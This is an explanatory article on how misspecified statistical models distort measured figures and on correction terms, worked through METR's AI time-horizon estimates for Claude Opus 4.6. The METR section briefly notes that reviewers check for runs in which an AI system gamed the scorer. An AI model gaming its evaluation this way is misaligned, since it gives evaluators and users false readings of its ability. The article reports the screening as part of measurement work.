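# Model misspecification and explicit correction terms in measuring AI capability and safety

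## What a fitted measurement is, and what it estimates when the model is wrong

In statistics, a model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Many of the figures quoted about AI systems are parameters of fitted models, including a system's ability score on a benchmark and its time horizon. The time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled-human working time, at which the system is estimated to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. When the fitted model leaves out a real effect, such as careless failures on easy tasks or mistakes by an automated judge, the figure is wrong and its error bar doesn't account for the error. Analysts can add a correction term, a parameter or function that represents the suspected effect, but this requires further assumptions. Most of the theory is decades older than language models, and economists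 are still adding to it.

### From a table of results to one number

An evaluation of an AI system produces a table. Each row is one attempt at one task, with a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. Suppose the table has 10,000 rows, of which 6,000 are passes. In the simplest model, every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The parameter is p, the unknown number that the analyst estimates from the data.

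For any candidate value of p, the probability of the recorded results is p^6000 × (1 − p)^4000. Statisticians call this expression the likelihood when they hold the results fixed and vary p. They usually work with its logarithm, which turns a product over attempts into a sum and peaks at the same place:

log L(p) = 6,000 log p + 4,000 log(1 − p)

The slope is zero at the peak, so 6,000/p = 4,000/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.60. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed results most probable. Dividing 6,000 by 10,000 gives the same answer here, but maximizing the likelihood can also fit success curves and ability scores with dozens of parameters, which simple division can't.

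A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that would cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random fluctuation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about 0.0049, so the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.61. A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution over p that expresses her beliefs before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior, which expresses her beliefs afterwards. With a flat prior and this many attempts, the central 95% of her posterior covers practically the same range.

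An analyst can check a fit using residuals and held-out prediction. A residual is an observation minus the fitted model's prediction for it, so each pass here has a residual of 0.40 and each failure has a residual of −0.60. Held-out prediction means fitting the model to part of the table, perhaps 8,000 rows, and testing how well it predicts the other 2,000.

### What misspecification is, and what it resembles

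Now give the table one more column, for the type of task. The system's true success rate is 0.9 on type A and 0.3 on type B, and the evaluator drew tasks from an even mix of the two. If the counts fall exactly where the true rates put them, the table condenses to this:

| Task type | Attempts | Passes | Observed rate | Rate under the one-rate model | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
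| B | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Both | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

No single p gives 0.9 in one row and 0.3 in the next, so the model is misspecified. Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, a handout for a statistics course, defines misspecification as the case where the true distribution of the data, g, differs from the model's distribution, f_θ, for every value of the parameter θ.

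Collecting more attempts reduces sampling error, the part of an estimate's error that comes from having a finite sample, but it doesn't narrow the gap between 0.60 and the true rate on either type of task. In a single dataset, though, the two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. Müller and Norets, in *Locally robust semiparametrically efficient Bayesian inference*, study departures from a model that are too small for any test to detect reliably, even in large samples, but that still bias the estimate by about as much as its stated uncertainty. In their example, a researcher estimates an average by fitting a symmetric, heavy-tailed curve to data that are very slightly lopsided. The resulting estimate is biased, but the researcher cannot know for sure that the curve is wrong.

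An overfitted model is so flexible that it fits the noise along with the signal. A model with a separate success rate for each of the 10,000 attempts would match the table perfectly but give no information about attempt 10,001. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) explains that held-out data usually expose overfitting. A misspecified model can pass the same check. The one-rate model, fitted to 8,000 rows, correctly predicts that about 60% of the other 2,000 attempts succeed, as long as those rows come from the same even mix. An analyst finds the misspecification only by sorting the residuals by task type.

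A model can be correct and still contain a parameter that the data cannot determine. A parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine it. Suppose an automated judge labels 6% of a system's answers harmful and never flags a harmless one. The true rate of harmful answers could be 6%, if the judge catches all of them, or 12%, if it catches half. The labels determine only the product of the true rate and the fraction the judge catches, so even a million more labeled answers would not let us estimate either one separately.

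Misspecification is hardest to notice when a test measures the wrong thing. If a system saw the solutions to a coding test in training, a simple statistical model may fit its results well, but the fitted number still does not measure its skill on new code. *The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2025) calls a model statistically misspecified when the distribution of the data contradicts it, and econometrically misspecified when it misstates the relation between the data and the quantity of interest. Any statistically misspecified model is also econometrically misspecified, but the reverse does not hold, so a model can fit the data exactly and still give the wrong value for the quantity of interest.

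Their distinction applies to the two-type example. If we delete the column that records the task type, we are left with 10,000 independent results with a success probability of 0.60. The one-rate model describes these data perfectly, so no test of fit can reveal a problem. Yet 0.60 is as wrong as before for anyone who plans to use the system on a different mix of tasks. Whether an analyst can detect this error depends on which data were recorded.

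### The pseudo-true value

Even when the model is wrong, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges, under standard conditions, as data accumulate. Its limit is the parameter value that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model.

Geyer derives it from the expected log-likelihood. Divide the log-likelihood by the number of attempts. By the law of large numbers this average approaches its expectation under the true distribution, E_g[log f_θ(X)], and so (under mild conditions) the value of θ that maximises the one approaches the value that maximises the other. Statisticians call this limit the pseudo-true value and write it θ*. An equivalent definition uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

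θ* = the θ that minimises KL(g ‖ f_θ), where KL(g ‖ f_θ) = E_g[log g(X) − log f_θ(X)]

The two definitions agree because log g(X) does not involve θ, so minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the expected log-likelihood. The divergence reaches zero at the true parameter if the model is correct; otherwise its minimum is above zero, and θ* is the best fit within the wrong model. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a monograph on the subject by the econometrician Halbert White, describes the change as giving up on convergence to the truth and asking for convergence to the best approximation to it. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) says the pseudo-true parameter is "not a consolation prize" but the fitting procedure's actual target.

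In the task example, let a be the share of type A tasks, so that the overall share of passes is q = 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a). The expected log-likelihood per attempt is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest at p = q. The pseudo-true value for an even mix is therefore 0.60. The divergence at this value is about 0.2 per attempt in natural-log units, which is the minimum over all values of p.

More data narrows the interval around this number. The interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70 at 100 attempts, from 0.59 to 0.61 at 10,000, and from 0.599 to 0.601 at a million. Suppose a company deploys the system on work in which only 10% of tasks are of type A. The success rate in deployment is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is outside the interval even at 100 attempts and about 49 standard errors below the estimate at 10,000. Someone who used the interval to estimate the success rate in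 deployment would grow more confident with every batch of tests without getting closer to 0.36.

So the pseudo-true value depends on both the system and the task mix. An evaluator can get any result from 0.30 to 0.90 for the same system by changing the mix. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, show the same thing for fitted lines. If the true relation between two quantities is a curve, the slope of the best straight line depends on where along the curve the data fall. They imagine a study of income and education in which the same curve holds for men and women, but the two groups have different levels of schooling. A researcher who fits a straight line to each group will find two different slopes and may report that education pays off differently by sex, even though the slopes differ only because the groups have different levels of schooling.

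Comparisons between AI systems can go wrong in the same way. A second system, with a rate of 0.85 on type A and 0.25 on type B, is worse than the first on both types. But on a suite with 80% type A tasks, it scores 0.73, higher than the first system's 0.60 on the even mix.

The estimate also depends on the fitting method. Maximum likelihood, applied to the one-rate model, counts every attempt equally. An analyst could instead compute the two rates separately and average them with more weight on the more precise one, which is efficient if both rates estimate the same number. Results on type A vary less (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), so type A gets 70% of the weight and the estimate is 0.72. If the model were correct, the two methods would agree as the data grew, but here they converge on different numbers. *Efficient GMM and Weighting Matrix under Misspecification* (2026) gives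 the general result for the generalised method of moments, a family of methods widely used in economics, in which the researcher picks parameters to satisfy a list of conditions on averages of the data. When there are more conditions than parameters and no setting satisfies them all, changing the weights on the conditions changes what the researcher is estimating.

### Robust standard errors, and what they leave alone

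The usual formula for a standard error relies on the model being right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, Econometrica, 1982) gives the version that doesn't need this assumption. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) traces this work back to papers by David Cox in 1961 and 1962 and by Peter Huber in 1967.

The formula combines two quantities, both calculated at the estimate. One is J, the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak: a sharper peak pins the parameter down more tightly. The other is V, which measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. To get V, take the slope that each observation contributes, square it, and add up the squares. If the model is correct, J and V have the same expected value, which statisticians call the Fisher information, and the variance of the estimate is 1/J.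 If the model is wrong, J and V can differ, and the variance in large samples is

J⁻¹ V J⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator, with V as the filling between two slices of J⁻¹.

The choice of standard error can make a real difference. Buja and colleagues ran an ordinary regression on 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, relating homelessness to features of each tract. For the percentage of industrial use, the usual standard error was 0.321 and the sandwich version was 0.592, which lowered the ratio of the estimate to its standard error from 2.8 to 1.5, below the customary threshold of about 2. For median income, the sandwich standard error was smaller than the usual one, at 0.108 compared with 0.187. In Berk and colleagues' data on 10,000 arrested offenders, the same correction raised the p-value for the link between age at first charge and number of charges from 0.001 to 0.19.

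Applying the formula to the 10,000 attempts, however, gives a robust interval of 0.59 to 0.61, the same as before. A pass contributes a slope of 1/0.6 and a failure one of −1/0.4, so V = 6,000/0.36 + 4,000/0.16, or about 41,667. The curvature J is the same sum, so the sandwich reduces to 1/J and the standard error is still 0.0049. For a pass-or-fail outcome with a single rate, the average determines the variance, so the misfit between task types does not affect the result.

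The sandwich matters under a different design. Suppose the evaluator drew only 100 tasks at random from the even mix and ran the system 100 times on each. There are still 10,000 rows, but results on the same task are now correlated, and the estimate depends heavily on how many of the 100 tasks are of type A. The true standard error is about 0.030, six times what the usual formula gives, and an interval based on it runs from 0.54 to 0.66. A version of the sandwich for grouped data, which Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger published in 1986, recovers this standard error. Over 98% of the variance in this design comes from the draw of tasks, and the rest comes from chance on individual attempts. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) makes the same split in general, between variation in the responses and variation that arises because the inputs are random and the model is wrong.

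The sandwich standard error can also be too large. If the evaluator had fixed the number of attempts at 5,000 of each type, one source of chance would disappear and the true standard error would fall to 0.0039, but both formulas would still give 0.0049. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) describes this pattern for regressions, where robust standard errors are accurate when the inputs are random and conservative when the researcher fixes some or all of them.

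All of this concerns the width of the interval. The 0.54-to-0.66 interval is valid for its design, but it is still far from 0.36 because it is an interval for the pseudo-true value of the test mix. The statistician David Freedman raised this objection in 2006. As *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* reports it, he accepted that robust standard errors can approximate the large-sample uncertainty of an estimate from a wrong model, but argued that they don't solve the main problem, since the parameter itself may have no useful meaning. White had not claimed otherwise. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) quotes his caution that the estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest", meaning that it may not converge to them even with unlimited data.

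### When the best approximation is worth having

Freedman's objection matters only when the pseudo-true value is useless, and Berk and colleagues deny that it usually is. They propose treating every regression as an approximation from the start. The best-fitting line through a population is a well-defined feature of that population, whether or not the true relationship is linear, and the sandwich estimator gives correct margins of error for it.

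They also doubt the alternative of improving the model until it passes every check. An analyst who tries one refinement after another on the same data tends to end up with a model that overfits, and the search invalidates the final standard errors. Sometimes the data don't include the variables that would fix the model. They add that none of this is a reason to skip the diagnostics.

Their defence holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as the data. A misspecified model's prediction at any given input has a bias that no amount of data removes, but under this condition the bias averages to zero over future cases. The one-rate model is wrong about every task in the example, by 0.30 in one direction or the other, yet a company whose customers bring an even mix can still use it to forecast total passes well. The same-distribution condition is hard to meet in AI evaluations,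 because test designers pick tasks that they can score, and users' needs aren't limited to such tasks.

It also matters whether the quantity of interest exists outside the model. A success rate in a given deployment does, because someone could count the successes. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) builds its theory on quantities like this, which stay well defined when the model is wrong, and studies how to choose an estimator that is robust to the misspecification. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio point out that a parameter defined only within a particular mathematical form has no true value if that form is wrong, so it makes little sense to ask how far an estimate is from the true value. They are discussing economic preference parameters, but the same problem seems to apply to ability scores.

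To see what researchers do about this in practice, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio reviewed 36 papers published in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that fitted models by the method of moments or a similar method. Of these, 22 had more conditions than parameters, so the data could have contradicted the model. Only three of the 36 reported the standard test for such a contradiction, or the J-statistic behind it, which measures how badly the best-fitting parameters still violate the conditions. Far more, 25, compared the model with the data by eye. Of the 22 papers with more conditions than parameters, 14 never used the weighting that would be most precise if the model were true. These choices suggest that the researchers take it for granted that their models are wrong and aim for the least bad answer.

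That attitude is sensible, but it leaves researchers a good deal of room to choose their results. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio prove that when misspecification is about as large as sampling error, a researcher can reach a range of estimates at a given standard error just by reweighting the conditions, and that the width of this range grows with the square root of the J-statistic. They recommend reporting the statistic even when the researcher has no interest in the test.

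*Efficient GMM and Weighting Matrix under Misspecification* observes that researchers interpret pseudo-true values case by case, because no general interpretation is available. Some deserve attention. For instance, when a treatment affects people differently, one common estimate is, under suitable assumptions, a weighted average of the effects on people whom the study's design nudged into treatment. A policymaker may well want that average, even though it is not the average effect on everyone.

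Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson are more pessimistic. They ask when a Bayesian decision-maker with unlimited data, and therefore no sampling error, would act as though the pseudo-true value were the truth. She would if her prior treated the misspecification as negligible and put hardly any weight on large departures. But if she mixes into that prior even the slightest amount of a fixed alternative that allows departures of every size, the result fails whenever the data show any misfit. They conclude that pseudo-true values matter for decisions only in special cases.

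They do offer an interval centred on the pseudo-true value, with a width that depends on how much the model's conditions disagree with one another. It applies only loosely to the task example, because the theory ignores the fact that rates must lie between 0 and 1. With two equally weighted types, at 0.9 and 0.3, the 95% interval is 0.60 plus or minus 3.8. This is several times wider than the full range of possible rates, which seems about right for someone who has seen two types of task and wants to generalise to others. With ten equally common types, five at each rate, the interval narrows to between 0.37 and 0.83. More attempts at the same ten types would not narrow it further. The guarantee assumes a prior under which the model is right on average, with departures equally likely in either direction. A deployment weighted heavily towards type B does not fit that assumption, and its rate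 of 0.36 falls just outside the ten-type interval.

### The form of a correction term

If the analyst knows or suspects what the model leaves out, she can put it in. Buja and colleagues show that any response splits into three parts: the best fit within the model, a systematic remainder that depends on the inputs, and noise. The split holds by definition and requires no assumption about the true process. A model without a correction term treats the systematic remainder as zero. Wilkinson and Lanyon, who write about computer simulations of physical systems, give it a term of its own, and the general form is

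observation = model prediction + correction + noise

In the task example, let s be +1 for type A and −1 for type B, and let the success probability be p + c·s. The parameter c is the correction, and setting it to zero gives the one-rate model. With test data split evenly between the two types, maximum likelihood now gives p = 0.60 and c = 0.30, which reproduces both rates exactly. For work with 10% type A tasks, the model correctly forecasts a success rate of 0.60 + 0.30 × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.36.

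A single number was enough because the example has only two types of task and the omission was known. When the shape of the omission is unknown, the correction can be a flexible function of the inputs, called a discrepancy function. Müller and Norets build a correction for a different purpose, to protect against departures from the model that are too small to detect. They add an auxiliary parameter that equals zero when the original model holds, and show that the bias from any such departure disappears in large samples. The added parameter also makes the estimate less precise. If the heavy-tailed curve in their example was already right, adding the parameter gives a wider interval than necessary.

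Correcting for task type also requires a column that records each task's type. Without that column, an even mix of tasks with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 produces the same data as an even mix with rates of 0.7 and 0.5, or a rate of 0.6 on every task. The analyst can still include c in the model, but it is no longer identifiable, so any value she reports for it comes from her prior.

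## How a success curve is distorted by effects it leaves out

In the two-type example, the analyst could correct the model only because her table recorded each task's type. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, records one such attribute for every task it uses, the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and bases its time horizons on that measure. Its curve leaves out differences in subject and messiness between tasks of equal length, as well as the tendency of capable systems to sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial.

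In March 2026 METR published a study of how much its horizon estimates depend on the analysis. Most of the detail is about Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic system that had the longest horizon at the time. Its published horizon was 12 hours, but some combinations of reasonable changes to the analysis lowered it to close to five hours.

### From 228 tasks to a time horizon

The March figures are based on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person between a second and a minute, 157 come from the HCAST benchmark, and five are long research problems from RE-Bench. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times (an average on a logarithmic scale) as each task's length. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

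Each AI system then attempts every task, typically eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers also check for runs in which the system gamed the scorer, according to METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The calculation doesn't use the system's own working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's.

METR fits one curve per system:

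p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length in human time, p is the predicted chance of success, and h and β are the two parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

The fitted values are those that maximise a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

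S is the share of the system's attempts at a task that succeeded. The 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, so each task's weight w is one divided by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Solving the curve for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with a slope of 0.6 it is a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 12 hours at 50% and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

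Two parameters can't describe the top and bottom of the curve separately. A later METR note by one of the original paper's main authors points out that a system can therefore get better at the hardest tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, repeating the fit on many resampled versions of the data. Each version draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within the families, then attempts within the tasks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The bootstrap accounts for the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the suite, which METR considers the largest source. But every resampled fit uses the same form of curve and treats the recorded task lengths as exact, so the interval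 does not account for errors in either.

### Failures on easy tasks

Suppose a system passes a very easy task nine times out of ten. The log-likelihood of those results is 9 log p + log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of success, and it depends heavily on how close p is to 1. The right-hand column multiplies p by 0.995, a reliability ceiling that METR tried as a correction.

| Success predicted by the curve | Log-likelihood, no ceiling | Log-likelihood, 0.995 ceiling |
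|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| 0.99 | −4.70 | −4.34 |
| 0.999 | −6.92 | −5.17 |
| 0.9999 | −9.21 | −5.32 |

Without the ceiling, the penalty for a single failure grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty. Lowering the prediction from 0.999 to 0.9 gains 3.67 units, which makes the observed results about 39 times as probable. (METR's formula uses each task's pass rate, so it divides all these totals by ten, but the comparison is the same.)

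The curve's predictions for easy tasks can be lowered only by reducing h or β. A smaller h would also lower the predictions for tasks of several hours, where the system does fairly well. So the best fit has a smaller β, which makes the curve flatter everywhere.

Flattening the curve to fit occasional slips on short tasks raises the 50% horizon of a strong system. Suppose the data for medium-length tasks fix the curve at 60% success for six-hour tasks. The odds of success there are 1.5 to 1, so the 50% horizon is h = 6 × 1.5^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. A slope of 0.95 puts the 50% horizon at 9.2 hours and the 80% horizon at 2 hours 8 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon rises by 2.6 hours to 11.8 hours, and the 80% horizon falls to 1 hour 10 minutes. The flatter curve fits occasional slips much better because it predicts failure on about one in 50 one-minute tasks instead of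 one in 400.

METR produced almost the same change with real data. It altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the system passed every attempt at every task under 15 minutes, then fitted the curve again. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. No other system's 50% horizon dropped substantially. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, none of which exceed 30 hours, so there was little data from tasks longer than its horizon to constrain the curve. In the worked example, the flat curve predicts 36% success on 30-hour tasks and the steep one predicts 25%, but the suite has too few tasks near that length to show which is more accurate.

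The 9-hour figure is not a corrected horizon, though. Some of the failures that METR erased may have been real inability rather than carelessness.

The reliability ceiling is a more principled correction, but a weak one. METR took the value from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts, and it says it did not consider the choice carefully. Its reported figures imply that the ceiling lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon only to about 11.2 hours. The effect may be small because a system that fails easy tasks more often than once in 200 attempts will still flatten the curve. In the table, lowering the prediction from 0.999 to 0.9 gains 1.92 units even with the ceiling.

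A ceiling also limits which horizons exist. If predicted success never exceeds 99.5%, no task is short enough to reach 99.9%, so there is no 99.9% horizon. Faulty tasks can have the same effect. According to METR's note, if broken or unfair tasks hold every system to 98%, the estimated 99% horizon will be zero for all of them. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, according to the same note.

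### The lapse rate in psychophysics

Psychologists ran into this fault long before anyone tested language models. In a typical detection experiment, an observer reports whether she saw a faint flash, and the researcher fits an S-shaped curve to the share of flashes she detects at each brightness. Now and then she blinks or presses the wrong key, so she misses a few flashes that nobody could fail to see. The usual formula for the curve allows for this:

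ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

F is the S-shaped curve, γ is how often she would be right by guessing, and λ is the lapse rate. METR's ceiling is the same formula with γ = 0 and λ = 0.005.

Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill used simulated experiments in 2001 to show that assuming a lapse rate of zero can badly bias both the slope and the threshold, which is the counterpart of the 50% horizon. They recommended estimating the lapse rate, λ, along with the other parameters but restricting it to a narrow range, such as 0 to 0.06. Nicolaas Prins repeated the simulations in 2012 and confirmed that ignoring lapses biases the estimates, but he found that Wichmann and Hill's remedy also left a systematic bias in both parameters. If even the brightest flashes in the experiment are a little hard to see, a steep curve with many lapses fits a handful of misses about as well as a shallow curve with none, so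 the data barely identify λ. Prins proposed adding flashes so bright that any miss must be a lapse, and estimating λ from those misses.

METR's suite already includes something similar, the 66 tasks that take a person a minute or less. If a system with a horizon of several hours fails one of these, either it made a careless mistake or the task is faulty. An analyst could estimate the ceiling from these failures instead of using a figure for humans.

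The same ceiling may not apply to longer tasks. A blink spoils one trial however bright the flash is, but a system takes many more steps on a four-hour task than on a one-minute task, and it can slip on any of them. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, treats a task as a chain of necessary steps and multiplies their probabilities of success. At 99.9% per step, a system would complete 99% of ten-step tasks and 61% of 500-step tasks. If this model is roughly right, slips are part of what makes long tasks hard, and a constant ceiling corrects for only some of them.

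### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's own code also flattened the curves. It maximised the log-likelihood minus a penalty on β², a form of regularisation, which statisticians often use to prevent overfitting. This penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior that the slope is near zero, meaning that long tasks are hardly more difficult than short ones. METR had no good reason to assume that, and it describes the penalty as a mistake.

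A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for a strong system, as in the six-hour example, but at a shorter one for a weak system, which fails most of the suite. Suppose the data fix a weak system's curve at 40% success on two-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is then 1.3 minutes with a slope of 0.95 and 1.0 minutes with a slope of 0.6. The penalty therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new systems. It also lowered 80% horizons for all systems.

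When METR fixed the code, 50% horizons for recent systems fell by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. The bootstrap could not have revealed the problem, because METR applied the same penalty to every resampled dataset.

### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each task's length as exact, though people differ widely in how fast they work. From tasks that several people completed, METR estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.8. When a researcher guesses the length instead, 80% of the guesses fall within a factor of four.

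Errors of this size bias the 50% and 80% horizons in opposite directions. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. A system that passes them gets credit for longer work than it did, which raises its 50% horizon. When a long task is recorded as a short one, a system that fails it appears to have failed easy work, which lowers its 80% horizon.

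As a simple check, METR capped every task length at eight hours. Recent systems' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks can't account for the high figures.

METR also tried SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", a method that the statisticians J. R. Cook and Leonard Stefanski published in 1994. An analyst who can't remove the noise from her data can still add more of it and watch what happens. METR first estimated the noise already present. On a natural-log scale it used a standard deviation of 0.78 divided by the square root of the number of successful human attempts, or 1.05 if a researcher had estimated the length. It then created 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels and fitted the success curve to every copy. Finally, it fitted a trend:

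horizon with m extra doses of noise = observed horizon × e^(km)

One dose is the amount of noise already in the data, so noise-free data correspond to m = −1. The corrected horizon is therefore the observed horizon times e^(−k).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. This implies that k is about 0.45, so one extra dose of noise raises the horizon by about 56% on average. Across individual copies with roughly one dose added, the horizon changed by anywhere from nothing to a 150% increase.

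METR warns readers not to put much weight on these numbers. SIMEX extends a trend into a region with no data, and it requires the analyst to know the size and form of the noise in advance. METR says it can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. But for systems older than Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon.

The human times have another problem that works in the opposite direction. METR discards failed human attempts, but if someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than five hours. According to METR's note, counting failures would lengthen the estimated task times, but people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If both corrections applied in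 full to Claude Opus 4.6, its horizon would be about 10 or 11 hours. This calculation is rough because the two analyses make different assumptions. An analyst who corrected for the noise but ignored the failed attempts could easily end up further from the truth than one who corrected for neither.

When ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final estimates, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. But if the recorded times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The rate of progress was much more stable, with the horizons' doubling time changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

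### Other curves, and how well they predict

The success curve need not be logistic. METR tried eleven alternatives, several chosen to be less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One of these, the Cauchy curve, approaches 100% much more slowly. Five units from its midpoint it predicts 93.7% success, while the logistic curve predicts 99.3%. Another option is to keep the logistic curve but minimise squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, so that no single failure can add more than 1 to the total error, however confident the prediction was. METR also fitted a Weibull survival curve, which treats failure as an event that becomes more likely as the task goes on, and several smoothing methods that assume no particular formula.

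Across the reasonable choices, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR combined five of the curves with SIMEX, on the full suite and on private tasks alone. For LOESS, one of the smoothing methods, it could not give an adjusted 50% horizon, because the added noise sometimes produced fits that never crossed 50%. The table shows the other four:

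| Curve | 50% horizon, unadjusted | After SIMEX | After SIMEX, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with 0.995 ceiling | about 11.2 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all systems | about 8.4 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11.2 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

(The approximate figures come from dividing METR's adjusted horizons by the percentage changes it reports.)

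The unadjusted estimates differ by more than three hours, but after the noise correction they are all within about an hour of each other. SIMEX lowers the shared-slope estimate by only 6%, compared with 36% for the standard curve. This suggests noise in the task lengths inflates the horizon mainly by distorting a system's individual slope.

To see which curve predicts best, METR used cross-validation. It removed one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared the predictions with the held-back results. It removed whole families because tasks within a family are so alike that leaving some in would have made the test too easy. The logistic curve with one slope for all systems had the lowest error on both error measures. The Weibull curve, LOESS, and most of the other logistic fits did about as well.

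There is a mathematical reason why a shared slope copes better with careless failures. If β is fixed, the likelihood for a system is highest when

Σ w (S − p) = 0

This condition says only that the weighted total of predicted passes must equal the actual total. A failure on a ten-second task therefore counts for no more than a failure on a ten-hour one with the same weight. When β is free, the fit must also satisfy

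Σ w (S − p) log t = 0

Each residual is now multiplied by the logarithm of the task's length, so the very shortest tasks, which sit at the far end of the log scale, have a large effect on the slope.

A critic of METR's chart had already reproduced its exponential trend using only each system's overall accuracy and a constant slope, and suggested that time horizons might add little to ordinary benchmark scores. This works because of the first condition. When all systems share a slope, a system's horizon is just its weighted score converted into hours. The conversion is still useful, because a score of 70% has no meaning outside its own benchmark.

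A shared slope can predict well even if the systems' true slopes differ. Each system's slope is estimated from only 228 tasks, so estimating the slopes separately may add more error than it removes. Cross-validation within the suite doesn't test how the curves behave beyond 30 hours.

### A few influential tasks

METR keeps 85% of the suite private so that developers can't train on it. As a check, it recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks. Most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10% in either direction, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

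To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training, METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on any of them. METR also ran simple checks of its own and found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks, which accounted for almost all of the difference. On one RE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every one. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. The RE-Bench problems involve optimising code or a model, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work in general.

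So both 12 hours and 7 hours seem to be fair estimates, each for a different mix of tasks. The estimate depends on the test mix, as in the two-type example, but here a handful of tasks accounts for the difference. METR thinks using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice from the start.

### Objections to the curve, and METR's revisions

In METR's model, the log-odds of success fall linearly as the logarithm of task length rises. An early objection concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 system with a published horizon of 59 minutes. It passed nearly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which seems to contradict that figure. But it failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours, and those failures, on about six tasks, lowered the whole curve. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity exercises, so the system may have been weak at cybersecurity rather than at long tasks.

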